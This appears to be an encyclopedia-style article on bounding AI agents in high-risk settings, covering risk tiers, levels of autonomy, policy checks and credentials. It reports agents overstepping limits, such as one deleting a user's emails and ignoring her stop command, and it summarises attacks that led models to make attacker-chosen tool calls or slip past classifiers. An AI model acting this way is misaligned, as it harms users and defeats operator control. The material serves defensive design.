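# Predefined operational boundaries and sandboxed autonomy for AI agents in high-risk settings

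## AI agents, high-risk settings and the idea of sandboxed autonomy

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools to reach a goal. Businesses and public bodies run agents that write and test code, resolve IT requests, answer customers and prepare payrolls. Where errors have serious consequences, the organisation running the agent usually fixes in advance what the agent may do, confines it to a restricted computing environment and keeps the power to stop it. Sandboxed autonomy is one name for this arrangement, in which the agent acts freely within the set limits.

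Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on exactly what counts as an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) apply a practical test, which is whether the system runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent by this test. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run such loops, but each handles one narrow kind of task, whereas an agent built on a language model can take on almost any work its tools allow.

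### How an agent carries out a request

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an AI agent to move the inspection of pump 7 to Thursday. The agent's language model can only generate text, so it needs the ordinary software around it, called the harness, to use the maintenance calendar. The harness gives the model the engineer's request, the company's standing instructions and descriptions of two tools, one that searches the calendar and one that changes it. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names the search tool and the term "pump 7". The harness runs the search and adds the result, an inspection on Tuesday, to the model's next input. The model then outputs a tool call to change the date. The harness makes the change and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the engineer that the inspection has moved.

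The model only produced text, and every change to the calendar went through the harness. An operator can set limits in the harness because it can check the model's text, hold it back or block the resulting action.

Suppose the company has a pump 7 at two sites and the model picks the wrong one. A chatbot would have given the engineer a wrong answer, and the calendar would not have changed until a person acted on the answer. An agent enters the mistake in the calendar itself, and its confirmation reads exactly like a correct one. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* (2026) draws this distinction between a chatbot being wrong and an agent doing something wrong. A chatbot's typical failure is harmful text, whereas *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists leaked private data, overwritten files and unauthorised decisions among the failures of agents.

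Errors also build on each other. United Nations University describes a hypothetical agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent tries a script, which fails because a software package is missing. Installing the package creates a conflict, so the agent changes another part of the system. It may eventually decide, without seeking the user's approval, that only a complete reinstallation will help. Each step is a sensible response to the one before it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows in February 2026.

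### Operator, action space and autonomy

In the pump example, the developer trained the model, the engineer is the user, and the water company is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its limits. IMDA and European law call this organisation the "deployer". The operator decides which tools the agent gets and, according to IMDA, remains accountable for what the agent does with them. This responsibility is harder to meet when the agent comes from a vendor, because the operator may know little about how it works.

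An operator can restrict an agent in two separate ways. One way is to narrow its action space, which is everything the agent can reach and do with its tools and its permissions on them. The other is to reduce its autonomy, which is how far the agent decides and acts without a human decision in between.

IMDA illustrates the difference with agents for software engineering. One has wide access but hardly any autonomy, since it can browse the web and read and modify files only with human approval at each step. Another has narrow access but high autonomy, since it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but cannot write to files or reach outside systems.

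The two agents fail in different ways. The safety of the agent that must always ask depends on the person who answers. One careless approval lets through anything within the agent's very wide reach, and people who approve requests all day tire of the alerts and come to over-trust a system that has usually been right. The agent that never asks doesn't rely on a reviewer, and its access limits the damage it can do. Engineers call the most damage an agent could do with its access the blast radius. But an agent with read access to every file can still put a password or a customer's details into its answer, and nobody will check the answer first. Which agent is safer depends on the files and the reviewer, so describing an agent as "highly autonomous" is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what it can access.

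Even the most capable model can run with almost no autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides autonomy into five levels and treats it as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a harness setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool.

### The three parts of sandboxed autonomy

Sandboxed autonomy has no agreed founding text, and people use the phrase loosely. Much of the guidance on this arrangement uses other terms; IMDA, for instance, writes of bounding risks by design. A workable definition has three parts: the agent acts freely, it does so within predefined and enforced boundaries, and a human or an automatic mechanism can override it.

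A predefined boundary is a limit on an agent's actions, data, spending, time or conditions of use that the operator sets before the agent runs. One of IMDA's case studies covers a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly payroll run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer.

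The sandbox is the confined environment in which the agent acts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as having limited resources and its own files, installed software, command line and browser, so that the agent's actions can run without directly compromising the host machine.

The override is any means of pausing, stopping, replacing or reversing the agent's action from outside it.

The boundary, the sandbox and the stop button each cover a gap that the other two leave open. Without the boundary, the agent can do whatever the sandbox permits, and useful sandboxes have openings. *Code as Agent Harness* puts network access, credentials and deployment commands in its highest permission tier because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. A payroll agent in a sandbox whose only opening leads to the bank can still pay the wrong people, and its supervisor has no written standard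 for when to step in.

Without confinement, a boundary covers only the actions its author foresaw, and an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a command line can reach the same result in many ways. At the start of the email search, nobody would have thought to forbid reinstalling the system, but in a sandbox the agent would have wrecked only a disposable copy.

An agent without an override can keep doing the wrong thing while staying inside its boundary and sandbox. United Nations University recounts a case reported by an AI security researcher at Meta. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, was supposed to handle her email inbox but began deleting messages. It did not comply when she told it to stop, an instruction that reached it as one more message. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, finds the same pattern in simpler systems.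 In 45 of the 81 control failures it counts, mostly with systems of low autonomy, control failed through the means people used to instruct the system. In one case, an Amazon Alexa, a voice-controlled speaker, began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its German owner was away. He could not stop it from his phone. The neighbours called the police, who entered the apartment and silenced the speaker by unplugging it. This override worked because it did not depend on the speaker's software.

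A regulatory sandbox, unlike a technical sandbox, is a supervised programme in which a company tries out a new product under a plan agreed with a public authority. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, provides for these programmes, and each member state should have at least one running by 2 August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, make clear that the plan may include testing in real-world conditions. An AI system in a regulatory sandbox can therefore run on an ordinary network and affect real people. Companies can also run agents entirely inside technical sandboxes without any regulator knowing about it.

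### Hard limits and soft limits

By definition, sandboxed autonomy requires enforced boundaries, which can be hard or soft. Software or hardware outside the model enforces a hard limit, so it holds whatever the model decides. A soft limit depends on the model following an instruction or on a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable) judging correctly.

Zed, which makes a code editor, says that by default its agent's terminal cannot write outside the current project's folders, write to the folder that holds the project's version history, or make network requests. The model may still produce a tool call that attempts one of these actions, but the attempt will fail.

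A soft limit on the same agent would be a standing instruction to ask before deleting a file. The model will usually comply, but IMDA warns that people can bypass such safeguards and that an agent may "forget" them. United Nations University adds that instructions become less effective over long chains of actions, when an agent has had the most opportunity to drift.

IMDA therefore recommends hard limits wherever a rule can express the risk, especially for the more dangerous actions. It also acknowledges that fixed rules cannot cover some risks. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms to list, so a model-based check may be the most effective safeguard available. A limit is "hard" because software outside the model enforces it, but that software can have faults, and an operator can configure it badly.

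### What makes a setting high-risk

Most AI agents work in settings where a mistake is only a nuisance. What makes a setting high-risk is some combination of how severe the harm from a mistake could be, how hard it would be to reverse, how quickly it could happen, and whether it could affect people who never agreed to the risk.

Severity is the most obvious of these. In IMDA's comparison, an agent that executes financial transactions can do more harm with one error than an agent that summarises internal meetings. The harm grows with the number and importance of the processes that depend on the agent.

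It is not always obvious whether an action can be reversed. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent to an outsider, and no database command can undo the obligations created by a contract or a sale. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. Correcting the entry for pump 7, for example, helps only if the engineer does it before the uninspected pump fails.

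IMDA notes that agents act too quickly for oversight to catch every unauthorised action before it does harm. But in an ambulance control room, delaying an action to check it may also injure someone.

A programmer who lets an agent run freely on her own laptop has consented to the risk, unlike a person who calls an ambulance and must rely on the dispatch software. The caller did not choose that software, cannot inspect its limits and has no other number to call. When the harm would fall on people who have not consented, the operator's tolerance for risk is a poor guide to how tight the limits should be.

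European law instead lists uses. Annex III of the AI Act names the areas in which an AI system can count as high-risk, and two of its entries concern emergencies and essential services. One covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The other covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities among them, dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Agents have no separate entry, so whether one falls under the Act's high-risk rules depends on its intended purpose.

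The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, start later than the law first provided. Under the Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, they apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. For AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A public control room that adopts a dispatch system in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before having to comply.

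Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The deadlines apply even if the remaining standards are not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November note for businesses, advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

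The list is also narrower than it sounds. A provider may conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, provided that it meets the Act's conditions and documents the assessment before the system goes on the market. The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which the infrastructure entry depends on. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property; a system that solely serves efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. The water company's agent would probably fall outside this definition if its vendor sells it solely to schedule inspections more efficiently, even though a wrong entry in its calendar could leave a failing pump unexamined.

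## How operators decide what an agent may do

Operators settle most limits before an agent starts work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment, and agreement on how to govern agents is strongest at the design and development stage. Operators list everything the agent could do, assign risk scores and tiers, set limits for each tier, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

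### Listing the possible actions

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, starts with a list of every tool, software interface and resource that the agent can reach in each phase of its loop. When several agents work together, the list also covers their messages to each other and the resources they share. For the water company's agent, the list would start with searching the maintenance calendar and changing a date. But the tool that changes dates may also be able to delete entries or alter another site's calendar, and the list has to include everything the tool permits, even if the company didn't want it for those uses.

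The list of what an agent may use should also include data. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines an agent's reach by the information it can access as well as the tools it can use.

Some agents can take too many different actions for an operator to list. A computer-use agent, for example, operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do whatever a person could do at that computer. Its operator can at best list the accounts and systems that the computer can log in to. IMDA also advises operators to ask whether a task needs an agent, since ordinary software that follows fixed steps works better for some tasks.

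### Scoring the risk of each action

IMDA divides its risk factors into those that affect the impact of a failure and those that affect its likelihood. Besides severity and reversibility, the impact factors include access to sensitive data, which is riskier if the agent can carry the data from one session to the next. Failure is more likely when the agent has more freedom to plan its own work, the task is harder, or more agents interact. For example, an agent is less likely to make mistakes when picking out action points from a meeting transcript than when applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders.

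Access to external systems raises both the impact and the likelihood of harm. The agent can leak data to an outside system or overwhelm it with requests, and a web page can contain text that an attacker wrote to manipulate the agent. IMDA therefore recommends that operators work out how an attacker might compromise the agent's system and trace where untrusted data could travel within it.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, used a shorter list when it replaced its own IT help-desk software with an agent. For each type of ticket, it asked how bad a wrong action would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a human could realistically review each step. These questions leave out the likelihood of error, which a company knows least about before launch. The third question is about the available safeguard more than the risk, but it still affects the decision, because the operator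 has to redesign or forbid a severe action that nobody can review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, offers a fuller set of criteria. Ghanem scores each action on its consequences, its reversibility, its urgency, whether an independent check on the result exists and whether an attacker could shape the agent's inputs. These scores limit how much autonomy the agent may have for that action. It may act entirely alone only if the harm would be low, the action can be undone quickly and automatically, a good independent check exists and attackers have little influence. An agent may therefore remove duplicate security alerts on its own, but a person must approve each merge of generated code that handles passwords.

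Under this rule, two companies can treat the same action differently. An agent may disconnect a live server without approval if its operator has tested automatic restoration, but otherwise it has to ask.

The rule is less clear about urgent actions. If there is no time for human review, it lets the agent act within preset bounds when the action can be either reversed or independently checked. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Ghanem describes reversibility as the defining property of actions that a machine may take at speed. Suppose an agent can remotely erase a stolen laptop after a separate system confirms the theft. The scoring rule could allow this urgent action because the theft can be checked, but Ghanem's description would exclude it because the erasure is permanent. An operator who adopts the scheme has to choose which standard to follow.

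### Sorting actions into tiers

Dayos used its scores to sort tickets into three tiers. About 60% of tickets are routine, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries, and the company rates these as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles them without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user who raised the ticket accepts it or objects, and the agent adjusts the solution until the ticket closes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning.

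Another 30% of tickets are moderately severe and only partly reversible, such as failed connections between business systems or updates to the list of accounts in the company's ledger. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes, permission changes and software releases to live systems.

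The percentages are shares of tickets, so they are a poor measure of how much of the risk Dayos has automated. The "fully reversible" label is also questionable. A company can reset a password again, but if the agent has reset it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The impostor would also be the user who confirms the agent's proposal, and the audit might find the mistake two weeks late. IMDA reports that Dayos retired its old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but gives no error rate for any tier.

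An operator can also apply one limit to everything an agent produces. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read customers' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they only extract, draft and check, while staff make every decision about the customer. Unlike help desk tickets, which can be handled separately, the parts of a wealth memo all feed into one judgement, so an income figure misread at the start can distort the conclusion. Staff therefore check the work after the agents assess the financial documents and again at the end.

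The pharmaceutical company MSD assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels, based on factors such as its permissions, data and human oversight. The level determines how much scrutiny the agent gets before launch. Agents at low levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels are reviewed by the company's enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that checks an agent's actions against company policy as it runs, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

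Agents built into outside vendors' products may by default act only within those products, because their behaviour across several platforms may not have been thoroughly tested.

Giving each agent one grade is easier to administer across a large company, but it can hide differences between the agent's actions. For example, an agent that can both read and change a clinical trial protocol gets a single grade. Dayos's method would put the two actions in separate tiers.

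### When human review is worth its cost

Every tier reflects a judgement about whether human review is worth the expense, and a simple calculation makes this judgement explicit. Suppose an agent takes N actions and gets a fraction p of them wrong. Each error costs L dollars, and the operator has a chance q of reversing it in time. The expected loss without review is:

N × p × L × (1 − q)

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real deployment.

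| | Refunds | Database deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions (N) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss per error (L) | $50 | $500,000 |
| Chance of timely reversal (q) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected loss without review | $100 | $50,000 |
| Cost of reviewing every action | $2,000 ($2 each) | $500 ($50 each) |

Reviewing every refund would cost twenty times the loss it could prevent. Reviewing every deletion would cost a hundredth of the expected loss, so it would pay for itself even if reviewers caught just over 1% of errors.

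Neither answer depends on a precise estimate of the error rate, p. Even if reviewers caught every error, they would be worth their cost on refunds only if the error rate exceeded 20%, but on deletions they would be worth it at any rate above 1 in 10,000. Better recovery changes the result more easily. If tested backups could restore a deleted database 99 times out of 100, the expected loss from deletions would fall to $500, the same as the cost of review.

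Operators rarely know p well, which weakens the calculation. If an agent completes 300 test deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for cases like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for inputs that make the agent fail.

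An average also doesn't show when errors occur or how many occur at once. Suppose the refund agent normally makes no mistakes, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty price update makes it get all 1,000 refunds wrong. The expected loss is still $100. But if the fault occurs, the company wrongly pays out $50,000 and, at the same recovery rate, never recovers $10,000 of it. The risk is even easier to miss with the deletions. If errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that all ten go well, so the company will probably see no warning before an error that loses it half a million dollars.

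For this reason, an operator also needs a cap on the worst loss that holds whatever the value of p. If the refund agent must stop once it has paid out $2,000 in a day, it cannot wrongly pay out more than that, even if every refund is wrong. The payroll agent from Terminal 3 has such a cap, a maximum total bank transfer. A daily total doesn't help with deletions, because a single deletion can cost $500,000. For deletions, the operator has to limit the action itself, for example by letting the agent delete only copies.

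The formula works poorly when the loss is an injury, because the operator would have to put a price on harm to someone else.

### Setting limits and accepting the remaining risk

IMDA recommends limits on the agent's access, its autonomy and the area it can affect. Access should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access it needs for its task. For example, a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the open web. The operator can limit autonomy by making the agent follow a written procedure instead of planning every step itself. The sandbox and the override limit the area the agent can affect. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

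Operators can also redesign a risky action to make it reversible. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft and the official record changes only after a separate step, so staff can discard the draft if it is wrong. Human approval cannot make an action reversible; for example, a payment is just as hard to recover after a manager has approved it.

How reversible an action is can depend on who it affects. IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions. Safin and Balta rate email as reversible in one example, a public-sector system that forwards incoming documents to the responsible department, because staff who receive the wrong document can correct the mistake. Both ratings are reasonable for their own recipients, so an operator should score "email a colleague" and "email a member of the public" separately.

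Some risk remains after all this, and the operator has to decide whether to accept it. Ghanem reserves this decision, and any decision to change the agent's limits, for a named, accountable person outside the team that builds or runs the models. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe a procedure under which the company can refuse an application. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level of autonomy, with people in full control, the company should redesign the application instead of deploying it. An operator can also refuse only part of the work. At Dayos, the agent runs the help desk but does not handle a tenth of the tickets.

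### The conditions under which an agent may run

Scores and limits assume certain conditions. An error rate measured in a normal month is of little use on a day when the payment system fails. Engineers of automated vehicles therefore define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, lists among these conditions restrictions on environment, location and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

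ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, gives two examples. A slow shuttle's domain may consist of fixed urban routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists. A system that drives a car on motorways may be restricted to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions.

According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within its defined domain, detects when it has left that domain, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can reach that state by handing control to a human driver or by moving to a condition of minimum risk. If the developer cannot show enough safety within the domain, it may have to narrow the domain.

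An operational design domain applies to the whole system and determines whether it should be running at all, whereas a list of permitted actions limits what the system may do while it is running. The motorway system may steer, brake and accelerate. Rain does not change that list, but it puts the system outside its domain, so the system must stop driving.

The same distinction applies to the refund agent. Its operator might require up-to-date price data, a normal volume of requests and a supervisor on duty. Suppose a fault on the website charges every customer twice, and requests rise fiftyfold. Each refund is still small enough for the agent to issue, but the volume of requests puts the agent outside its domain, so it should hand over to staff, even though this is when customers most need their refunds.

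Software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy is a high-risk parallel to AI agents. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a narrative review by Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), recommends mandatory human review when uncertainty is too high. The paper lists unusual anatomy, changes after surgery and poor images among the situations that raise uncertainty. An outline with an implausible volume could trigger a review, as could a disagreement between two independent AI models.

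The review contrasts how two chatbots handled uncertainty. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave inaccurate legal guidance and had no reliable way to detect when it was uncertain or to pass hard questions to experts. Klarna, a financial technology company, requires its chatbot to transfer a customer to a person when the chatbot's confidence falls below a set threshold.

Detecting the edge of the domain is probably harder for an office agent than for a car. Road engineers share a vocabulary for operating conditions, which the international standard *Road Vehicles* organises into a hierarchy. IMDA's risk factors do not provide an equivalent vocabulary for office work. An agent's confidence is also an unreliable signal. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which a third of a chatbot's cancer treatment recommendations departed at least partly from medical guidelines, with the errors mixed into accurate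 text. Where possible, an operator should choose conditions that ordinary software can measure, such as the age of the data or the number of requests in an hour.

### Levels of autonomy

Some schemes summarise an agent's freedom as a level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the essay, "operator" means the person using the agent, not the organisation that deploys it.

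The essay shows how one agent, given the same tools and request for a research report, would behave at each level. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps when called. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off on consequential actions. An observer can watch the agent's activity and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

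This scheme specifies what a person is supposed to do, which the phrase "human oversight" often leaves vague. By design, it does not cover which actions the agent can take.

Safin and Balta also grade the action space, which they call agency. At the lowest of their five levels, the agent only works on text that someone gives it. At the second level it gains safe internal tools, and at the third it gains read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

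One argument is that operators must set an agent's agency (what it can do) and autonomy (how much it acts alone) together. The more an agent acts alone, the fewer of its errors people can correct, so the less it should be able to do. An agent that monitors new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard can run almost unattended because it cannot alter official records. An agent that updates official records is viable if a person triggers each step. An agent that files contracts entirely alone faces the highest technical and legal barriers.

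Zheng and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what the company permits. They describe two deployed systems, each running one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a badly managed repair can corrupt other data, so a supervisor approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers analyse about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and wrongly sized equipment is very hard to correct once it is down a well.

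The company can tighten or relax an agent's permissions without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues also warn against rating components one by one. Each agent in the drilling system is at the third level of capability, but together they can pursue a larger goal and reach the fourth.

The schemes differ on how much autonomy a simple agent may have. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on permission, so a basic forecasting tool can only ever advise. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows a limited agent to run without supervision if its task is narrow and simple. The ceiling prevents a company from giving open-ended work to a system that cannot do it, but it makes little sense for a calculator that runs reliably in the background. Zheng and colleagues also accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with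 their ceiling.

A level number means nothing unless the reader knows which scheme it comes from, as the different meanings of level 4 show.

| Scheme | What it grades | Meaning of level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | The user clears obstacles and approves consequential actions |
| Safin and Balta, agency | What the agent can reach and change | The agent can make outside changes that are cheap to undo |
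| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the company authorises | People set goals and limits but do not approve each step |
| Ghanem | Who decides and acts | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all |

None of these works shows that using its scheme makes agents safer. Zheng and colleagues write that their two systems demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no error or incident figures for either and leave evaluation to future work. Safin and Balta also leave empirical validation to future work, and their curves relating agency to autonomy are sketches not based on measurements. Ghanem presents the paper's central claims as hypotheses and says what would refute them.

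*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes measuring an agent's level of autonomy by the least human involvement it needs to reach a chosen success rate. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add involvement until it reached that rate. An independent body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. However, the amount of help an agent needs is close to a measure of its capability, and the paper's main argument is that autonomy is a choice separate from capability.

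A more basic check would be whether two reviewers, working separately, assign the same agent to the same level. Zheng and colleagues want their criteria to produce this consistency but have not yet reported whether reviewers agree.

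## How permissions are enforced on each action

The harness applies an operator's limits by running a policy check on each tool call before executing it, without querying the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the underlying principle that the model may propose any action, but a small, predictable program must authorise each one.

### One tool call through the check

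Suppose a support clerk gives the refund agent a customer's complaint, and the model outputs a tool call to refund $40 on an order. The company's rule might read:

```
RULE for issue_refund
  allow if    the order belongs to the customer who complained
              and the amount is no more than the customer paid
  ask above   $100
  daily cap   $2,000 across all conversations
```

The check applies the rule in a fixed order, and the first line that fits decides the outcome:

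```
check(call, agent, user, task):
  request = standard_form(call)
  rule    = find_rule(agent, task, request.tool)

  request is malformed                       -> REFUSE
  no rule exists                             -> REFUSE
  the user may not do this personally        -> REFUSE
  a condition of the rule is false           -> REFUSE
  spent_today + request.amount > daily cap   -> REFUSE
  request.amount > ask-above amount          -> ASK A PERSON
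  anything else                              -> ALLOW

  log the request, the rule and the decision
```

In standard form, the tool, the order number and the amount are separate fields that software can compare. The check looks up the order's owner and price in the company's database, because the model may have them wrong. If the agent has already paid out $1,970 that day, the check rejects a $40 refund for exceeding the cap, even if every other condition is met. The harness returns the reason to the model, which can pass it to the clerk or try something else.

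The check also has to reserve the $40 as soon as it allows the refund. Otherwise, two refunds that arrive together could both pass against the same remaining budget. If a manager takes an hour to approve a larger refund, the check has to run again before the payment, since the day's total may have changed.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports what such a check caught on a benchmark of simulated customer service. The most common violations were 572 calls that the agent had no authority to make. In 338 of them, the agent changed something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something the customer did not own (some calls did both). Another 551 calls were invalid, nearly all from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's own device. The benchmark simulates ordinary service work, so a check can be useful even when nobody is attacking the agent.

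Rules on tool calls fail if the agent can reach the payment system another way. An agent with a command line and a stored password could pay the same refund without making the tool call that the rule covers. The most reliable remedy is to keep the password away from the agent. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design for cloud infrastructure in which the agent holds no credentials and the servers accept changes from only one program, called the broker. The agent can still request any change, but the request has to go through the broker.

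General-purpose tools are hard to check even when the call is routed correctly, because a command's effect depends on its full text. LEANGUARD stops any call whose effect it cannot model. In tests that included attacks, these made up 13% of the calls it stopped.

Ordinary access systems mainly check who may open a resource, which isn't enough to control an agent's actions. *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) compares a model of good practice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with 38 case studies of attacks on AI systems. CISA's model had no directly relevant control for 59.7% of the attack stages. Adding controls on the agent's actions raised direct coverage to 84.4%. These figures come from matching controls to descriptions of past attacks, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the controls stop them.

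### Identity, credentials and caps

The check can apply the right rule only if it can identify which agent is making the request and for whom. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking that identity to a person, department or supervising agent for accountability. Records should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a named user. If the refund agent uses the clerk's login instead, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's refunds from the clerk's, and the company cannot block the agent without locking out the clerk.

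An agent proves its identity and permissions with a credential, such as a password or digital token. IMDA advises limiting each credential to a particular scope and a set time or session, and preventing the agent from passing it on. A thief can do much less with a credential that covers refunds on one order for ten minutes than with a permanent key to the payment system, which puts every account at risk.

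Enforcing the rule that users cannot give an agent more authority than they have themselves takes more than a check on the agent. Suppose the refund agent serves the whole support team, so it can read orders from every country. A clerk who may see only domestic orders could ask it about a foreign one. The agent has permission to read that order, but the clerk does not. The check should therefore allow only the overlap (∩) of three sets of permissions:

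allowed = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's needs

If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent should receive only permissions within this overlap, so that authority never grows along the chain.

Current systems enforce agents' permissions imperfectly. According to IMDA, these systems typically have permissions fixed in advance and logins designed for one person, whereas an agent may act for several people with different rights or start other agents. It can also be unclear whose authority applies. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read her emails and carry out the tasks that other people have written in them.

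A spending cap works only if the agent cannot edit the running total and the total includes everything spent from the budget. A cap of $2,000 per conversation does little to limit daily losses if the agent can hold a thousand conversations a day. Rate caps mainly give people more time in which they might notice a fault. A faulty agent issuing ten $50 refunds a minute would reach the daily cap of $2,000 in four minutes, but at one refund a minute it would take forty. Requests for human approval sometimes need a cap too, because an attacker may try to flood reviewers with them.

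### What prompts, classifiers and hard limits guarantee

The company could instead write its refund rule into the agent's instructions. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested how well restrictive instructions hold, in 4,000 trials on five models. Under permissive instructions, a fixed set of attack prompts got o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to make the attacker's tool call 96% of the time. Under restrictive instructions, the rate fell to 40.5%, but the user's request also changed, so the instructions may explain only part of the drop. With new attack prompts, o4-mini never made the call under either set of instructions. Three of the other models hardly ever made it. Such instructions are a poor basis for handling money because their strength varies so much with the model and the wording.

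Training can make a model more careful. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared a trained and an untrained model under the same least-privilege rules, and the trained model's rate of safe task completion was 34 percentage points higher. According to the paper, training cannot provide the guarantee that a permission gate does.

Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

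1 − 0.99ⁿ

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Repeating the same request would probably not achieve this, but an attacker who learns from each refusal might do better. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports that under repeated, adaptive attacks, the attacker's success against guardrails approached certainty, while success against a sound policy check levelled off at whatever the policy allowed.

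| Type of limit | What decides | What the operator can rely on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent's own model | Usually fewer bad actions | The model ignores the instruction, or an attacker overrides it |
| Classifier | A program that has learned from examples | A detection rate for cases like those in its tests | An unfamiliar or repeated attempt gets through |
| Hard limit | Ordinary software applying a rule | Every forbidden call fails, if the check covers all routes | The rules permit something harmful or forbid something useful |

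According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), hard limits help only where the state of the system shows whether an action should be allowed. For example, an order database can show whether the company has already refunded an order, but not whether the parcel arrived broken.

Within that range, a hard limit can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* points out that some tools accept a forbidden change without raising an error. The change corrupts the record and the task fails, with no warning to the agent. If a check blocks the change, the record stays intact and the agent can try another way.

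### Designs that narrow permissions to the task

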